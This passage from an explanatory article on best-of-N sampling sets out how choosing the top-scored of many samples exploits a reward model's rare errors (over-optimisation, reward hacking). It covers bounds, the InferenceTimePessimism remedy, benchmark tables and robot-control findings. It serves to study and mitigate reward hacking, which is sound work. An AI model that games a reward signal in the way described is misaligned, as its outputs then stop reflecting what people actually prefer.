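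Recalibrating the scores does not help. If the software converts every 80 to 65 and every 90 to 85, the scores may match the reference better on average, but the order of the answers stays the same.

### Rare answers that the scorer overrates

In Zhang and He's formula, the correlation never changes, so quality either rises with N or falls from the start. In practice, quality often rises and then falls, which is called over-optimisation. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the scorer's errors on rare answers.

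In an invented example, a tenth of the answers to a question are good, and the scorer gives them 0.9. Nearly all the others are mediocre and get 0.5. One answer in 10,000 is terrible, but the scorer gives it a perfect 1. Best-of-16 returns a good answer 81% of the time and the terrible one only 0.16% of the time. Best-of-10,000 returns the terrible one 63% of the time. An ordinary test of the scorer would probably miss this flaw, because the terrible answer is too rare to affect the average error much.

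Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy. Leaving out constants, it has the form

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \frac{A}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

ε is the scorer's typical error on ordinary samples (the root of its mean squared error). A is larger when the model rarely produces the kind of answer that the comparison policy gives. The first term falls with N because good answers become more likely to appear among the samples. The second rises because the search reaches more of the scorer's mistakes.

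With A = 4 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.33 at N = 16, 0.22 at N = 64, 0.34 at N = 256 and 0.64 at N = 1,024. It is lowest at N = (2A/ε)^(2/3), or about 54. Halving the scorer's error raises the best N to about 86. These numbers only illustrate the bound's shape, since nobody knows A and ε for a real question. Huang and colleagues point out that the turning point can differ from one prompt to the next, so it is hard to choose a safe N in advance.

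Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much selection can favour a rare answer. It aims for the distribution

$$\pi'(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\, \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{R(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where the software chooses λ so that the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, while the KL penalty in the background section leads to an exponential. In the example, setting β = 0.02 makes λ about 0.7. Mediocre answers then get a multiplier of zero, good ones get 10, and the terrible one gets 15. The terrible answer's probability rises from 0.01% to 0.15% and stays there however many samples the system may draw.

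In practice, the system estimates λ from a batch of samples, then goes through the samples in order and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. Here it would accept a good answer two-thirds of the time and never accept a mediocre one, so it would go through about 15 samples on average before returning one.

The next table shows the relative change in accuracy on school maths problems when the system could use up to 8,192 samples from Phi-3 Mini, a small language model.

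| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma, 2B | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama, 3B | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, ordinary best-of-N gave worse answers than a single sample, and the remedy prevented this. With the two strongest, best-of-N did as well as the remedy or slightly better, even at this extreme N. The comparison somewhat favours the remedy, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for it but not the best N for best-of-N.

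Sriraman and Block (2026) returned to the question in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They note that in the earlier experiments, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly gave better answers than the remedy or needed fewer samples. They also measure success by win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one, instead of average reward. Reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of their scores means more than the size of the gaps between them. Judged by win rate, best-of-N is optimal if N is chosen well. If N is too large, reward hacking still makes the results worse, and they propose a simpler penalty that provably prevents this decline.

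Other remedies change the scorer or add randomness to the choice. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot control test in which the system chose randomly among 75 candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. This worked better than always taking the top-scoring candidate, but the best degree of randomness depended on the kind of error and on whether the goal was safety or completing the task.

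The simplest precaution is to choose N using a measure other than the scorer. A developer can generate answers at N = 4, 16 and 64, have people who hold the preference compare them without seeing the scores, and stop where their ratings level off. The scorer's ratings can't show where to stop, because adding samples never lowers the highest score. The test is worth repeating for each kind of preference, since a scorer that judges "concise" well may judge "playful" poorly.
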